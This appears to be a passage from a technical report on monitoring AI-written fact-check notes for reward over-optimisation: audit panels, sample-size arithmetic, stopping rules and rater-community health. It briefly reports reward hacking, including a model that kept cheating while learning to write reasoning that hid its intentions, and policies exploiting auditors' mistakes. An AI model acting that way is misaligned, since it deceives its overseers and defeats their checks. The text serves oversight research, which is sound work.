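Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when bad outputs are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If one output in a hundred is bad, only about 15% of the flagged outputs are bad. A rise in the flag rate can still prompt an investigation.

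Developers should be wary of using any of these signals as a reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating. The model continued to cheat but learned to write reasoning that hid its intentions.

### Fresh ratings from the same raters

Asking the original raters to judge new outputs shows where the reward model mispredicts their ratings, but not where the ratings themselves are wrong. Suppose the reward model predicts that raters will prefer the latest version to the previous one in 70% of comparisons, but they prefer it in only 55% of 400 comparisons. The standard error is about 2.5 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, and the reward model needs new training data.

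A larger reward model is a poor substitute for human evaluators if it was trained on the same data. In *Helping or Herding?*, an evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward models detected less reward hacking than a general language model that was not trained on those comparisons. The first evaluator probably shared some of the reward models' mistakes.

### An audit panel

An audit panel checks quality carefully, and its verdicts are never used in training. Its members need time, access to sources and knowledge of the subject. They should not know an output's score, its ratings or which model version produced it. Judging accuracy separately from tone makes them less likely to miss a false claim in a well-written output.

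Comparing the panel's judgments with the raters' judgments of the same outputs measures rating error directly. If the panel finds mistakes in 8% of the outputs that raters approved from one model version and 15% from a later one, approval has become a less reliable sign of accuracy.

Afrin and Shihab showed that random error in a quality check looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges being tested. They propose using two checks with independent errors and keeping only the part of the judges' apparent error that both checks reveal. This works poorly if both checks rely on the same faulty source.

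Audits can also improve training. Moya and colleagues used them to discourage wrong answers that the checker had accepted. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. But a policy trained on audit verdicts can learn to exploit the auditors' mistakes, so the developer needs a separate panel to measure the result.

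The panel should look especially closely at the highest-scoring outputs, because further optimisation will make outputs like them more common. Best-of-100 sampling, for example, has a 63% chance of choosing a response from the top 1%. Suppose one response in a thousand is an exploit and every exploit scores in the top 1%. A tenth of the responses in the top 1% are then exploits, so a 95% chance of finding one takes only 29 random audits there, compared with about 3,000 across all responses.

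The panel still needs a random sample, since some failures have ordinary scores. To estimate overall accuracy, it must weight each group by its share of outputs. If accuracy is 80% in the top 1% by score and 90% elsewhere, overall accuracy is 89.9%. Auditing equal numbers from both groups and taking a simple average would give 85%, falsely suggesting that accuracy had fallen.

### How many outputs to audit

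Suppose a developer wants to know whether accuracy has fallen from $p_1=0.90$ to $p_2=0.85$. The usual standard is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of randomly chosen outputs needed from each version is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives 682, and a slightly more exact formula gives 686, so the panel should audit about 690 outputs per version. Smaller changes need far larger samples:

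| Fall in accuracy | Outputs to audit per version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 85% | 690 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,840 |

Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because differences in difficulty between prompts no longer affect the comparison. Suppose the old version is right and the new one wrong on 7% of prompts, and the reverse is true on 2%. Accuracy again falls by five points, but about 280 prompts are enough to detect the drop.

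Mistakes by the auditors increase the sample needed. If they misjudge 5% of correct outputs and 5% of incorrect ones, a real fall of 5 points appears as 4.5, and the sample for separate prompts grows from 690 to about 1,050.

A random audit of 690 outputs is unreliable for finding rare harms, because it has only a 50% chance of including a failure that occurs once in a thousand outputs.

### When to stop training

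*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that stops training when an outside measure of quality falls at two checks in a row, and keeps the best version saved so far. In simulated training runs, 60% of which eventually over-optimised, the rule stopped 99.3% of the over-optimising runs and only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss plateaued instead stopped 38.3% of the over-optimising runs and 24.7% of the healthy ones.

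Noise in the quality measure made the rule less reliable. In the simulations, quality fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after its peak.

| Standard deviation of noise | Over-optimised runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.12 | 69.6% | 14.0% |

The false-alarm rates are low partly because quality kept rising in the simulated healthy runs. If quality had levelled off and the readings differed only through independent noise, ten readings would include two falls in a row 77% of the time.

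A safer rule is to compare each new version with a reference version, such as the last one the developer approved. Training stops if reward has risen and the audit shows either that quality has fallen by more than chance can explain or that any gain is too small to justify continuing. The developer should choose the minimum gain, the sample size and the dates of the checks before training begins.

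An audit that finds no significant improvement may still be too small to rule one out. If both versions score 90% in audits of 690 outputs each, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −3 to +3 percentage points. A developer who would continue training only for a gain of at least four points can stop, but one who would continue for a single point needs a larger audit.

Repeated checks also need a correction. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of falsely showing a change, the chance of at least one false result is 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks, which leaves each check a 0.5% chance of a false result. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% with 80% power then takes about 1,160 outputs per version instead of 690.

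If auditors keep adding verdicts on the same two versions, each result includes the earlier verdicts, so a milder correction is enough. For five equally spaced looks, Stuart Pocock's standard method uses a significance threshold of 1.6% at each look. In both cases, a developer can pause after a first alarm and audit new outputs before deciding whether to abandon the run.

### Outcomes that arrive later

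Some mistakes become clear only later, for example when a source retracts the claim a note relied on or a user regrets following a chatbot's advice. These outcomes can reveal errors that raters could not have known about. They also help test the audit panel. If the outputs it approved later prove mistaken as often as those it rejected, its checks add little.

When a note loses its helpful status, that is weaker evidence than a retraction, because the community that changed the rating is the same one that gave it. Regret is also an incomplete signal, because it misses people who never discover their mistake, such as the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs.

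Delayed outcomes also come too late to stop most training runs. If they take 30 days to arrive and a company releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, it will have released 144 versions before it sees the first results. Delayed outcomes are more useful for deciding which faster measures to trust.

### The condition of the community

Ratings can become less reliable even when the writing model has not changed. The first thing to monitor is the number of ratings per note, since models can write notes faster than volunteers can rate them. It helps to track the share of notes with very few ratings as well as the median number of ratings. To reduce the load on raters, Li and colleagues suggest reusing approved notes when a claim reappears and grouping near-identical drafts so that raters see only a few distinct ones.

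The number of raters can hide how few people do most of the work. If $s_i$ is rater $i$'s share of all ratings, the effective number of raters is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If activity is as uneven as on Community Notes, 10,000 raters are equivalent to at most about 1,400 equally active ones. If this effective number of raters falls, the reward increasingly depends on the habits of a small group.

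Turnover among raters can change average approval even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose half the raters approve of 80% of notes and the other half approve of 60%, for an average of 70%. If stricter raters leave until they make up a fifth of the community, average approval rises to 76%. Comparing approval among people who rated in both periods separates this effect from a real change in the notes.

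Coordinated raters tend to give the same ratings to the same notes at similar times. Two people who each rate 20 notes chosen at random from 10,000 will share only 0.04 notes on average, so sharing ten by chance would be very unlikely. Popular notes attract many unconnected raters, so a detector has to account for popularity. It will still miss a group that spreads its votes over time and behaves normally on most notes.

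Raters' standards may shift as they get used to polished machine text. A platform can detect this by periodically adding a fixed set of old notes to the rating queue. These notes should concern facts that have not changed since they were written. If approval of new notes rises from 60% to 66% while approval of the old ones rises from 60% to 65%, most of the apparent improvement comes from more generous rating. Adding notes with known errors, visible only in the queue and excluded from the scoring, would measure how often raters catch mistakes.

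### AI help for raters

If raters catch fewer mistakes, AI could help them check notes. Li and colleagues proposed AI debates, which have some support from experiments on other tasks.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people who saw AI-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people judged answers to questions about stories they had not read. They were right 84% of the time after two debaters had argued for opposing answers, and 74% of the time after hearing one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debaters were people, so the result is stronger evidence for the debate format than for AI debaters.

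Shorter debates have been less successful. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people a single argument for each of two answers to hard reading questions, but people did not answer more accurately. Critiques can also introduce errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that an AI critic caught many real faults in code but also reported nonexistent ones. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent faults than the critic alone.

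A trial on Community Notes would therefore have to measure how many accurate notes raters reject, as well as how many false ones. Suppose 5% of notes are false, and AI critiques raise the share of false notes that raters reject from 50% to 70%, but also raise the share of accurate notes they reject from 10% to 20%. For every 1,000 notes, raters would reject ten more false ones and 95 more accurate ones. Showing everyone the same critique could also give raters on both sides the same mistaken belief, which the bridging score would not correct.
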